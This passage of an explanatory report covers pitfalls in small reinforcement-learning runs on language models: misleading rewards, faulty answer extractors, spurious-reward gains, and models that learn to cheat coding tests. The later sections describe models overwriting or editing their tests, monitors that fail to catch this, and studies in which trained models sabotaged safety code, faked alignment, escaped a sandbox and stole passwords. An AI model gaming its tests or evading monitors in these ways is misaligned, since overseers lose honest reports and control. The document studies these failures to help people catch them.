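Some agreement between judges is reasonable, because five good art critics would also agree about many paintings. But Narreddi's team had included technique and depth to reward qualities that a merely recognisable flower might lack, and those scores rose and fell with recognisability, so they gave the model little reason to paint anything better. None of the nine signals rewarded variety, so the model could paint the same flower every time without lowering its reward.

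### Comparing paintings instead of grading them

Narreddi made two main changes. The original judges had given each painting a score from zero to ten, and the scores had bunched near zero. In the new version, a judge model compares the new painting with each reference painting and picks the better hibiscus watercolour. The reward is the share of comparisons that the new painting wins. With two references, that share can be 0, 0.5 or 1, so even a small difference in quality can change the reward noticeably.

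Narreddi rated 1,664 generated images by hand as "love", "okay" or "nope". The 117 images (7%) rated "love" became the first references. Narreddi's choices replaced the judge's own standard for what counts as a seven out of ten.

The new reward function had four parts:

- comparisons with the reference paintings: 60%
- HPSv3: 30%
- a pass-or-fail check that the code compiles and uses p5.brush: 5%
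- a pass-or-fail check of the code's length: 5%

With the same starting model and training data, the next run reached 0.65 three times faster and kept climbing. The programs also shrank from 13,500 tokens to under 2,000. Prime Intellect's *Models & Pricing* lists separate charges for the tokens a model reads, writes and trains on, so shorter programs would save money on a service like this.

The two rewards measure different things, so the faster climb to 0.65 is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the first reward, 0.42 of the 0.65 could come from length and the code checks. Under the second, the two pass-or-fail checks and a perfect HPSv3 score add up to only 0.40, so a model at 0.65 must win at least 42% of its comparisons with paintings Narreddi had picked. A score of 0.65 probably meant better paintings in the second run, but the graph doesn't show how much better.

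Narreddi changed several parts of the reward at once, adding pairwise comparisons, dropping the redundant judges, tripling the weight of HPSv3 and cutting the weight of length. Narreddi reports only one run with each reward, and the person whose taste defined the new standard also judged the results. The account is good evidence that the first reward was badly designed, since the correlations and the constant length score explain what went wrong, but it is weaker evidence that adding pairwise comparisons fixed the problem.

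### An open reproduction

Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) describes an independent attempt to repeat the second version. Narreddi had not published the original code, so Hugging Face built its own environment and a new pool of 178 hand-rated paintings. It then trained the same Qwen model with three weightings. The first-third and last-third columns show the average reward in those parts of each run.

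| Comparisons | HPSv3 | Steps | First third | Last third | Share of canvas painted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 60 | 0.58 | 0.71 | Barely changed |
| 30% | 60% | 110 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.13 to 0.30 |
| 60% | 30% | 110 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.11 to 0.23 |

All three models learned to avoid nearly blank canvases and shapeless washes. After that, the good paintings hardly improved without comparisons but did improve with them, at least as measured by the reward. This supports Narreddi's remedy, though the run without comparisons was also much shorter, and Hugging Face reports only one run per weighting. Nobody has repeated the run with the original nine signals.

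Even with the comparisons, the paintings within each of Hugging Face's runs looked alike. Hugging Face attributes this to the pool, which contains only one subject. A user who wants variety has to include it in the pool or reward it directly.

The model also failed to follow an instruction that the reward didn't enforce. The prompt specified 15 to 30 filled shapes, but the paintings averaged between seven and nine. The number of shapes was almost unrelated to the reward, so training did little to move the model toward the requested range. A non-expert may easily assume that training teaches the model to follow whatever the prompt requests.

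Comparisons also add some luck to the reward, because some reference paintings are harder to beat than others. Hugging Face used the same four references for every painting in a group, so a hard set lowers all the scores together and most of the effect cancels within the group, just as the length score did. The effect still shows on the graph of average reward. In one run the average fell by half a point from one step to the next, mostly because of harder references, while the paintings looked about as good as before. Narreddi's diagram shows two references drawn separately for each painting. In that arrangement, the luck doesn't cancel within the group, and a mediocre painting can get a high advantage because it was compared with weak references.

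The judge may be inconsistent. Hugging Face showed it each pair of pictures in both orders, which guards against a preference for whichever comes first. But HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-judge-led*, the page for the model trained with Narreddi's weights, lists the comparisons as the noisiest part of the reward and notes that nobody had tested whether the judge scores the same image the same way twice.

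### When the reward is not to blame

Before any of these runs worked, Hugging Face had a series in which the reward stayed flat. It tried replacing the reference pool, removing noise from the rendering and switching off the comparisons, but none of these changes helped. The reward was flat because the learning rate was too low and fell too quickly, and because LoRA was training only ten of the model's 40 layers.

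GRPO's division by the standard deviation also caused trouble. If the earlier example included a fifth painting that scored zero because its code failed, the standard deviation would rise from 0.02 to 0.26. The four good paintings would then have advantages of +0.38, +0.54, +0.46 and +0.61, so the update would make all four more likely and barely distinguish the best from the worst. Hugging Face switched off the division.

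A picture took 69 to 96 seconds to render, and the time limit was 90 seconds. At first, a painting that ran out of time scored zero, the same as a bad one. Equipment failures caused about 1.5% of the scores across all the runs and 5.2% in the worst run. Hugging Face now leaves such attempts out of the group.

The run with Narreddi's weights took 34 hours and 49 minutes on an H200. At the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assumed for the H100 in PostTrainBench, that would cost $87 to $104, but an H200 is more powerful and usually costs more. A second large GPU had to run HPSv3 throughout, so one successful run probably costs a few hundred dollars, not counting failed attempts. The model made about 880 practice paintings during the run. Rendering them in a browser took 70% to 80% of the time, so the H200 was probably idle for most of the run. Narreddi's own run may have cost more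 or less than this.

A hosted service, such as the one Prime Intellect's *Releasing Lab* (2026) announced, would have spared Hugging Face some of these problems. But the customer still supplies the measure of success, so Narreddi's first reward would have failed there too.

### Why the team found the fault

Narreddi's team noticed the problem because they looked at the paintings. Even someone who has never heard of GRPO can see that the flowers on a page all look the same. A coding agent told to raise the reward could have spent the night adjusting the learning rate without looking at any of the pictures.

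It also matters which pictures the user looks at. In Hugging Face's run without comparisons, the reward for the best painting at each step rose by 0.034, while the reward for the median painting rose by 0.155. Someone who saved only the best painting from each step would have missed most of the progress. A random sample from the beginning, middle and end of a run is more informative, and an agent can put one together in minutes.

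The pictures showed that something was wrong, but the team found the cause by examining each signal separately. A total of 0.65 doesn't show that the length score has stopped changing or that five judges are giving nearly the same answer. A user can ask the agent to report the average and spread of every signal at each step, and the correlations between signals, which takes little code. The user still has to know that a spread of zero or a correlation near 1 is a warning sign.

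Other goals are harder to check by eye. A model trained to write kinder emails might use the same three sympathetic phrases every time, but each email would seem fine on its own, and the user would have to read twenty together to notice. Advice about medicines or contracts is even harder to check, because a fluent wrong answer can look just like a right one to a person who needs the advice. A user can't judge a translation into a language they don't read, however many examples the agent shows them.

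Pairwise comparison doesn't remove this difficulty, because somebody still has to choose the references. Narreddi could tell a good watercolour from a bad one, and a lawyer could do the same with contracts. A tenant who wants a model to check leases would need a lawyer's ratings, or the model would learn to produce output that merely looks convincing to the tenant. Even in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, a model's score can rise without its mathematical skill improving.

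## When a rising score does not mean a better model: small mathematics runs

In 2026 an individual researcher published a small open testbed that trains one model with different rewards and measures each result in more than one way. A beginner's first RL experiment could easily have a similar setup. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, has half a billion parameters, and the problems come from GSM8K, the school mathematics dataset used in Hugging Face's tutorial. Each run used 100 problems with eight attempts at each, so the model learned from only 800 answers. One run needed just two T4s, an older type of GPU also available in Google's Colab notebooks.

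The prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer between two tags. The researcher first tried three rewards:

| What earned the reward | Answers with tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tags around the answer, right or wrong | 0.438 to 1.000 | 0.228 to 0.025 |
| The right number anywhere in the text | 0.390 to 0.062 | 0.258 to 0.335 |
| Both, weighted 30% and 70% | 0.390 to 0.838 | 0.258 to 0.325 |

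Accuracy here is the share of answers whose last number matches the answer key. In the first run, the reward reached its maximum while accuracy fell from 23% to 2.5%. Most of the fall came early. By step 20, 97% of answers had tags, but only 6% were right. After that, nearly every attempt earned the same reward, so further training could not restore accuracy. The published figures don't show what the model stopped doing that had led to correct answers. The researcher ran each reward only once, but the fall is far too large to be noise in the test.

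### One answer, three scores

To measure accuracy, a program first has to find the model's answer in its text. The code that does this, the extractor, is often part of the reward function. Twinkle's *GSM8K Reward*, for example, looks for a number in a box or after a row of hash marks, compares it with the answer key and returns 1 or 0. Small projects often use the same function for the reward and the accuracy graph, so a mistake in the extractor distorts both in the same way and can't be detected from the graph.

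Suppose a problem asks how many good pencils remain if there are 12 boxes of 6 and 30 of the pencils are broken. The model writes that 12 × 6 = 72 and 72 − 30 = 42, so 42 good pencils remain in the 12 boxes. A lenient extractor, which accepts the right number anywhere in the text, gives this a 1. A strict one, which reads only the text between answer tags, gives it a 0 because there are no tags. An extractor that takes the last number reads 12 and also gives it a 0. If training teaches the model to put tags around the 42, the strict score rises from 0 to 1 although the answer is the same. The lenient extractor can instead give a 1 to a wrong answer, such as when a model reaches 42, adds 12 by mistake and answers 54.

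The researcher ran all three extractors on 500 real answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 also read each one to determine which final answer the model had given. In an earlier trial of 50 cases, Haiku had agreed with the researcher's labels on 48, and the other two were the researcher's mistakes. By Haiku's reading, 140 of the 500 answers (28%) were correct.

| Extractor | Accuracy it reports | Right answers missed | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement (F1) |
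|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last number | 26.6% | 12 | 5 | 0.938 |
| Anywhere in the text | 38.4% | 5 | 57 | 0.813 |
| Between the tags | 9.2% | 96 | 2 | 0.473 |

F1 combines the two kinds of error into one score, where 1 is perfect:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{right answers accepted}}{2 \times \text{right answers accepted} + \text{wrong accepted} + \text{right missed}}$$

In a further run, the researcher used the strict extractor as the reward. Its accuracy score rose from 0.100 to 0.270, which looks like a model that has nearly tripled its skill. But the strict score is the share of answers with tags multiplied by the share of those that are right:

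$$0.417 \times 0.24 \approx 0.100 \qquad\qquad 0.890 \times 0.30 \approx 0.270$$

The extra tags alone account for about two thirds of the gain. Measured by the last number, accuracy rose only from 0.265 to 0.282.

The way the model generates its answers matters as much. By the last-number method, the untrained model scored 0.265 when it picked each word partly at random, as it does during training, and about 0.440 when it always picked the most likely word. That difference is larger than the improvement from any of these runs. A user who tests the model one way before training and the other way afterwards will mistake the difference for an effect of training.

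The last-number extractor was the most accurate, yet the model trained with it did worst on the final test, scoring 0.320 against 0.460 for the untrained model. This finding is weaker than the testbed's others because the test had only 50 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about seven percentage points. *Binary Beats Tiered*, a similar hobby project by tripathysagar, used 660 test problems, which brings the error below two points.

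Professional grading software can also reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty graders. In one of these studies, four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the answer key.

### Random rewards that raised scores

Some grading errors do surprisingly little harm. If a checker wrongly accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, and does so at random, the remaining learning signal is

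$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

A perfect checker has J = 1. In one experiment in the survey, the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. Errors that the model can learn to trigger are far worse, whether in a mathematics checker or in coding tests. A rule that wrongly rewarded the word "python" cut accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%.

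Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a model's score can rise even when a coin toss decides which answers to reward. A coin toss accepts half the right answers and half the wrong ones, so J is 0 and the model should learn nothing. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, where it started at 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
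|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A second measurement exposed the bad reward in the testbed, but it would not have done so here, because accuracy on separate test problems also rose. A user whose reward function ignored the answers could have seen accuracy go from 49% to 71% and concluded that the reward worked.

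The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo, two other families of open models, improved little or got worse with the same spurious rewards. The effect was also small for Qwen on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models. Rewards other than the correct one changed its accuracy on that test by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### What the model already knew

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model writing Python code in its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. The researchers got much of the benefit without training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy to 64.4%. The same sentence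 cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so writing code helps only models that are good at it.

Memorization may also explain part of the gain. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none. It had evidently seen many of the test questions before, so RL might only have made it better at recalling the answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped reliably. These results are good evidence of contamination, but they don't prove that it caused the whole gain, because long calculations with decimals also differ from competition problems in other ways.

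Neither account explains how rewards assigned by coin toss can push a model in a consistent direction. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the model. With a typical limit of 20%, a word with probability 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. A word with probability 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the limit, which is impossible. Random pushes up and down should cancel out, but clipping stops some of the upward pushes on rare words and none on very likely ones, so the model drifts towards what it already tends to do. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw a similar drift in a toy problem with two equally good choices. GRPO came to favour whichever choice was more likely at the start, but a simpler method did not.

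Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that clipping is too weak to supply a useful signal and reported gains in Llama models as well. They argue that random rewards do a strong model little harm because it gives few wrong answers for them to reinforce.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training two saved versions of OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards. Depending on which version had written the answers, the later version gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, and the earlier one gained 0.6 or 2.9. Answer quality can't explain the difference, since both versions trained on the same answers. Leaked test questions can't fully explain it either, because the problems were newly generated. Results also varied widely between runs. In the condition where the later version gained 4.5 points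 on average, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the mechanism is still in dispute. But under all the competing explanations, a coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so any gain must have come from abilities or memories the model already had. A good score after RL is therefore weak evidence that the reward function works, especially with a Qwen model and an old test. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. Hugging Face's tutorial also uses Qwen, so a beginner who follows it probably will too.

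### Baselines that were too low

A model can also appear to improve because it was tested badly before training. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on RL for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the score given for the untrained model was well below its official score or its score on a standardised test. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when tested properly. Likely causes included an unsuitable prompt format, an answer extractor that missed correct answers, a poor randomness setting and a length limit that cut answers short.

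The standardised baseline score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 was 64.3%, not 49.4%, which reduces the gain from random rewards from 21.4 points to 6.5. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team found that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as the original 21.4-point gain from random rewards.

Subtracting one test's baseline from another test's result isn't a fair comparison either, because a better test might have raised the trained model's score too. The critics accepted that both models should be tested the same way, but as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. Their comparison shows that the reported gains are unreliable, but not that they are zero. Wu and colleagues did test Qwen2.5-Math-7B under the same conditions before and after RL. They found that its apparent gains came largely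 from adapting to a chat format that had lowered its initial score.

Bugs can also lower a baseline. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces the reported success of five new training methods to a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used library. The bug silently discarded part of the data during SFT, which weakened the ordinary method that the new ones were compared against. It also affected other tools built on the library, including Hugging Face's trainer. With the bug fixed, ordinary SFT followed by RL beat all five new methods on the kind of problems used in training. Specialists published the original comparisons, and a coding agent that installs the same library gets the same bug.

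### Checks for a small run

Most of these errors are cheap to catch:

| Possible error | Check | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned the format, not the task | Score the saved answers with a second extractor | Almost none |
| The baseline is too low | Retest the untrained model with a better prompt and a few examples | Minutes |
| The model remembers the test | Use private or newly generated problems | The work of writing them |
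| The model has got worse in a way no score measures | Read twenty random answers from before and after | A quarter of an hour |
| The gain does not depend on the reward | Train again with a coin toss as the reward | Another full run, or several |

The checks don't replace each other. A held-out test doesn't help if the same faulty extractor marks it, and a second extractor wouldn't have exposed the coin toss. Only the random-reward control tests the reward function itself, but its results vary so much that a single run can mislead. Gupta and Joshi also recommend a control that rewards only the format, and testing on more than one family of models. Someone who only wants a better model may not care why it improved, and can leave the control runs until last. As in PostTrainBench, a better prompt is worth trying first.

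No study seems to have counted how often coding agents run these checks on an RL experiment without being told to. The closest evidence comes from data analysis. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), nearly all agents began by inspecting the data, and 97.9% ran some analysis before writing a script, although the prompt partly encouraged this. Inspecting the data would catch few of the errors in the table.

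Evidence on controls is less encouraging. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) reports that its agents mostly failed to pair a proposed change with an experiment that could test it. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes an agent whose baselines failed a required sanity check. After many more experiments, the agent recorded the failure and accepted it. In AutoRL, a team of agents did find the faulty grader by reading the model's answers, but the single Codex agent mostly adjusted settings.

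Such problems are hard to detect from the agent's final report alone. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could tell which automated research projects had leaked test data. The model was right 45.5% of the time when it had only the finished paper, no better than guessing, and 80.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

Agents can run controls when someone requires it. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), Claude Code and Codex wrote and ran the experiments, but every analysis script first had to give the right result on cases with a known effect and on cases with none. The checks caught two errors, including a statistic that counted decisions a player had made without ammunition. One sentence in the request for a small mathematics run could set a similar rule, requiring the agent to score the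 untrained model, the trained model and a coin-toss run on the same new problems with the same two extractors before it reports a gain.

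## Small models that learn to cheat coding tests, and whether the habit spreads

A model that learns programming through RL usually earns its reward by passing tests. If the tests run in the same environment as the model's code, that code may be able to change them. The model can then earn more reward by disabling the tests, without writing better programs.

### A small model that replaced its tests

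An open training environment released in December 2025 leaves this gap on purpose. Its developers rewarded Qwen3-4B for solving medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. A function called `run_tests()` checks each solution, but the model can replace it by writing its own function with the same name. The developers mentioned the function's name in the prompt but didn't tell the model that it could do this. A beginner could accidentally leave the same gap by loading the tests before running the model's answer in the same program.

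The developers also ran the real tests separately, and counted a solution as cheating if it passed only the model's own version. Before training, the model tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its answers. Cheating became the dominant behavior in every run after about 80 to 100 training steps. The finished models cheated on 79% of new problems, and on another 14% they solved the problem but still replaced the tests. This evaluation varied the function's name, so the models had learned more than a single name. Models trained the same way with the gap closed almost never cheated.

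In some runs, correct solutions also became rarer towards the end, because the model no longer needed them.

Each run used GRPO and LoRA and took about three hours on four H200s. Longer runs on five GPUs cost about $60, so at the same rate these would have cost about $40 each, which a hobbyist could afford.

### Why a model has to find a cheat before it can learn it

RL can't reinforce a cheat that the model never tries. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a simulation of GRPO with a small, fixed set of possible actions. Traits that went along with high rewards became more common, but a trait that none of the actions displayed could not become more or less common.

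Even a very rare behaviour can occur often enough for training to reinforce it. The LeetCode runs used 256 rollouts per step, so at a rate of 0.09% the untrained model would try to replace the tests about once every four or five steps, or about 18 times in the first 80 steps, even if training did nothing to encourage it. If the rate had been one in a million, a run of 200 steps would probably have contained no attempts.

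How much GRPO reinforces a successful cheat depends on the other attempts at the same problem. Suppose a group has 16 rollouts, one cheats successfully and the other 15 fail. Counting success as 1 and failure as 0, the advantage of the cheat is

$$A = \frac{1 - \frac{1}{16}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{16} \times \frac{15}{16}}} = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$$

If eight of the others had solved the problem honestly, the cheat and the honest solutions would each get an advantage of only 0.88. Training therefore reinforces cheating most on problems that are too hard for the model. A beginner who gives a small model difficult problems in the hope that it will learn more also strengthens the incentive to exploit a loophole.

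A model has to find a cheat before it can learn to use it, and a prompt that lists forbidden cheats can evidently give it the idea. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute trained four open-weight models on programming problems that could be passed with any of three cheats. When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most settings. In another version, the prompt didn't mention the cheats, but the models had earlier trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing them. The two Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI then learned to cheat, while OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models did not.

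### When cheating was hard to produce

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wanted models that cheat so that it could study how to detect and prevent cheating. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own faulty checker, and a secure checker scores the same code for comparison. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, that could in principle let a model work out the checker's flaw.

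The group trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in many variations: it allowed one attempt or several with feedback, changed the mix of exploits and adjusted the settings. The models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the scores from the faulty and secure checkers grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Some of that gap came from programs that used no exploits but had bugs the faulty checker missed.

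Qwen3-4B is from the same family and cheated in every LeetCode run, so the family alone can't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that one trick worked on every LeetCode problem, and each success made the model use it more often. When there are 26 types of exploit, success at one helps with the others only if the model learns something general about looking for flaws. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to learn this.

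A second experiment supports that suspicion. The group used SFT to train models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on the other 13 types. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

Qwen is not necessarily the safe choice for a small run. The GPT-OSS models were the ones that failed to learn cheating from documents in Golechha and colleagues' experiment, while Qwen3-4B learned it without any help when the loophole was simple. How a model responds depends on the loophole and on its earlier training, and neither is easy for a non-expert to judge.

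### A few bad examples can be enough

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler task, in which the model must combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives one file for its answer and another with the test, and can change both. A solution that passes the altered test without solving the original puzzle counts as cheating.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat through RL alone, and the other six got better at the puzzle. Training with a flawed reward often works as intended, because the model may never find the flaw, or doing the task may be easier than exploiting it.

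The researchers then added a common preparatory step. They collected worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. When o4-mini couldn't find an answer, it occasionally cheated. Those solutions also passed and made up about 1.2% of the collection, fewer than 200 examples.

After SFT on this collection, the models still hardly ever cheated. Once RL began, several of them learned to cheat within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles. Llama3.1-8B never learned to cheat, and some smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000. Three small models started cheating earlier when the share was higher.

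This matters for non-experts because coding agents often prepare a small model by training it on a stronger model's answers, and passing the tests is the obvious way to choose which answers to keep. A user who tested the model after SFT would find almost no cheating. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before SFT and ran the same RL, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried. To find those examples, they had to check every answer against the original puzzle instead of trusting the test, but only once, before training.

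### What stopped the cheating

The LeetCode environment's developers tried several remedies, running each three times. Most of these used a monitor that checks each rollout and flags suspected cheating. The training program can either subtract a penalty from a flagged rollout's reward or screen the rollout out so that it doesn't directly affect the update.

| Monitor | With a penalty | With screening |
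|---|---|---|
| Perfect, using the real tests | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 0% cheating | One run learned to cheat |
| Judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Some protection | Two runs learned to cheat |

The models trained with the perfect monitor also became better programmers than those trained with the gap closed, which the developers had not expected. But a user who has the real tests can use them as the reward, so the imperfect monitors are more realistic. The judge caught 85% to 95% of the cheating but also flagged so many honest solutions that it was right only about half the time. Models trained with it learned noticeably less about programming.

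Penalties generally worked better than screening, but one run shows how a penalty can be too small. A correct solution earned 3 points plus 0.5 for the right format, and the penalty for a flagged cheat was 3 points. The developers had made the monitor wrong 10% of the time on purpose. A cheat that it caught earned 0.5 and one that it missed earned 3.5, so the average was

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

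An honest attempt that failed earned only 0.5, so cheating still earned a higher average reward than failing honestly. A penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.1, but it would also have increased the penalty for honest solutions that were wrongly flagged.

Results varied a lot with the random seed. Most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a cheating rate of 40% to 60%. With the 90%-accurate monitor and a penalty, the cheating rate averaged 15% over three runs, but only one of the three had learned to cheat.

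In the Countdown experiment, a strict instruction not to change the tests suppressed cheating but also reduced correct answers to zero, and a milder instruction left correct answers at about 40%. Penalties of 0.25 to 0.75 for cheating brought it below 20% while correct answers kept improving. Even with the largest penalty, cheating still earned a reward of 0.25, more than the zero for an honest failure. The penalty probably worked anyway because the model could often solve the puzzle and earn the full reward of 1, which was much harder to do with the LeetCode problems.

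Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the user tells the model to exploit the loophole during training and removes that instruction afterwards. The model is meant to associate cheating with the instruction and stop when it is gone. This almost eliminated cheating in the finished Countdown model, although correct answers fell early in training and only partly recovered. In the LeetCode environment it gave modest protection at best, and in some runs the model learned to cheat almost all the time.

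For a small run, preventing the model from tampering with the tests is easier than any of this. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the tests in files the model can't change and comparing the files before and after each attempt. A coding agent can set this up in minutes. But a model that can see the test cases can still cheat by writing the expected answers into its program.

Memorising sample answers doesn't help a model pass hidden tests. For *X-Coder* (2026), researchers trained a model on synthetic programming problems and read 700 of its solutions by hand. They found cheating patterns in 60, mostly memorised sample answers. Of these, 59 failed all the hidden tests, and the other also contained a correct general solution. Cheating therefore added almost nothing to the model's reported score, although the 59 programs still wouldn't have worked for a user.

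### Does the habit carry over to other programming?

Khalifa and colleagues tested their cheating models on HumanEval, where the models could see up to three test cases for each problem and the rest were hidden. A judge model decided which solutions cheated, for instance by copying expected answers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated changed as follows:

| Model | Before training | After SFT and RL |
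|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

The cheating carried over to HumanEval but took a different form. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had almost always disabled the test on the number puzzles, while on HumanEval the models wrote the expected answers into their programs, so they seem to have learned something more general than one trick. The size of the effect is less certain, because the figures are cheating's share of the solutions that passed. If training also made the models worse at solving problems honestly, that share would rise even if they cheated no more often.

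Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, saw a similar effect with GPT-OSS 20B. They trained the model with RL in programming environments with known loopholes, then tested it on new tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate on these tasks rose from 3% to 38% after the training.

They also tried to prevent this with character training. Before RL, they taught the model a set of rules, including never to game an evaluation, using documents, examples and a judge that rewarded following the rules. The model still learned to cheat on programming tasks, and continuing to reward the rules during RL made no difference. But on short writing tasks unlike the programming problems, it cheated less than the original GPT-OSS. Character training may therefore help limit how far the habit spreads, even if it doesn't stop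 the habit from forming.

### Does cheating make a model worse in other ways?

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads it to behave badly in unrelated situations. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested for it by training models on *School of Reward Hacks*, a collection of harmless tasks whose prompts reveal a flawed grading method. Khursheed and colleagues give the example of a thank-you note scored by how often it contains phrases like "grateful". Most of the training examples showed a model exploiting the flaw, and Taylor's team found that the resulting models misbehaved in other ways too. Because the team used SFT on examples chosen to show cheating, the result shows that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often an ordinary RL run would cause it.

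In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment closer to ordinary training. They told a model about possible cheats, either in the prompt or through invented documents mixed into its earlier training data. They then ran RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process where those cheats worked. According to Khalifa and colleagues, the models that learned to cheat went on to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research code and pretend to share their developers' aims. Inoculation prompting reduced this spread.

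Golechha and colleagues' experiment was an attempt to repeat this with open models and tools, which is closer to what a non-expert might use. The cheating appeared reliably, but the wider misbehaviour did not. These are the results for the two Olmo models that had learned about the cheats from documents, with two seeds each:

| Model | Average over six misalignment tests | Frame Colleague test alone |
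|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

The first model's average comes almost entirely from one test of whether a model will frame a colleague, and its average over the other five is only 2.4%. The 7B model also became slightly more misaligned after the same RL with the cheats disabled, so cheating can't account for the whole increase. For the 32B model, the invented documents had raised the average before RL began. When the prompt described the cheats instead of the documents, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat, but its misalignment hardly increased.

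Inoculation prompting worked less well here than at Anthropic. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on Olmo 7B, including some that allowed or requested cheating. The model learned to cheat with all six, and runs with inoculation prompts produced the most misaligned behaviour on two of the tests.

Based on these results, a small run with a faulty reward could produce a model that misbehaves more generally, but this is far from certain. The researchers also gave the models the idea of cheating, in the prompt or through the documents. A non-expert's run would usually lack this help, so the model might never start cheating.

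With much more training, the effects can be severe. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained a model comparable in size to its Opus models on 80 real training environments with known loopholes. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. The model never made such attacks before this training. The trained model behaved well in tests that had no clear grader or no way to gain reward by misbehaving, so a few ordinary conversations would not have revealed the problem. No hobbyist can afford training on this scale. Qi and colleagues call their conclusions tentative.

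### Models that try to please the grader

Reward-seeking is a possible explanation for this pattern. A reward-seeking model has some representation of what the grader rewards and acts on it, even when the user or developer wants something else. A model can also reward hack without being reward-seeking, for example by learning to skip difficult tests out of habit, with no representation of a grader. A reward-seeking model, in turn, may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

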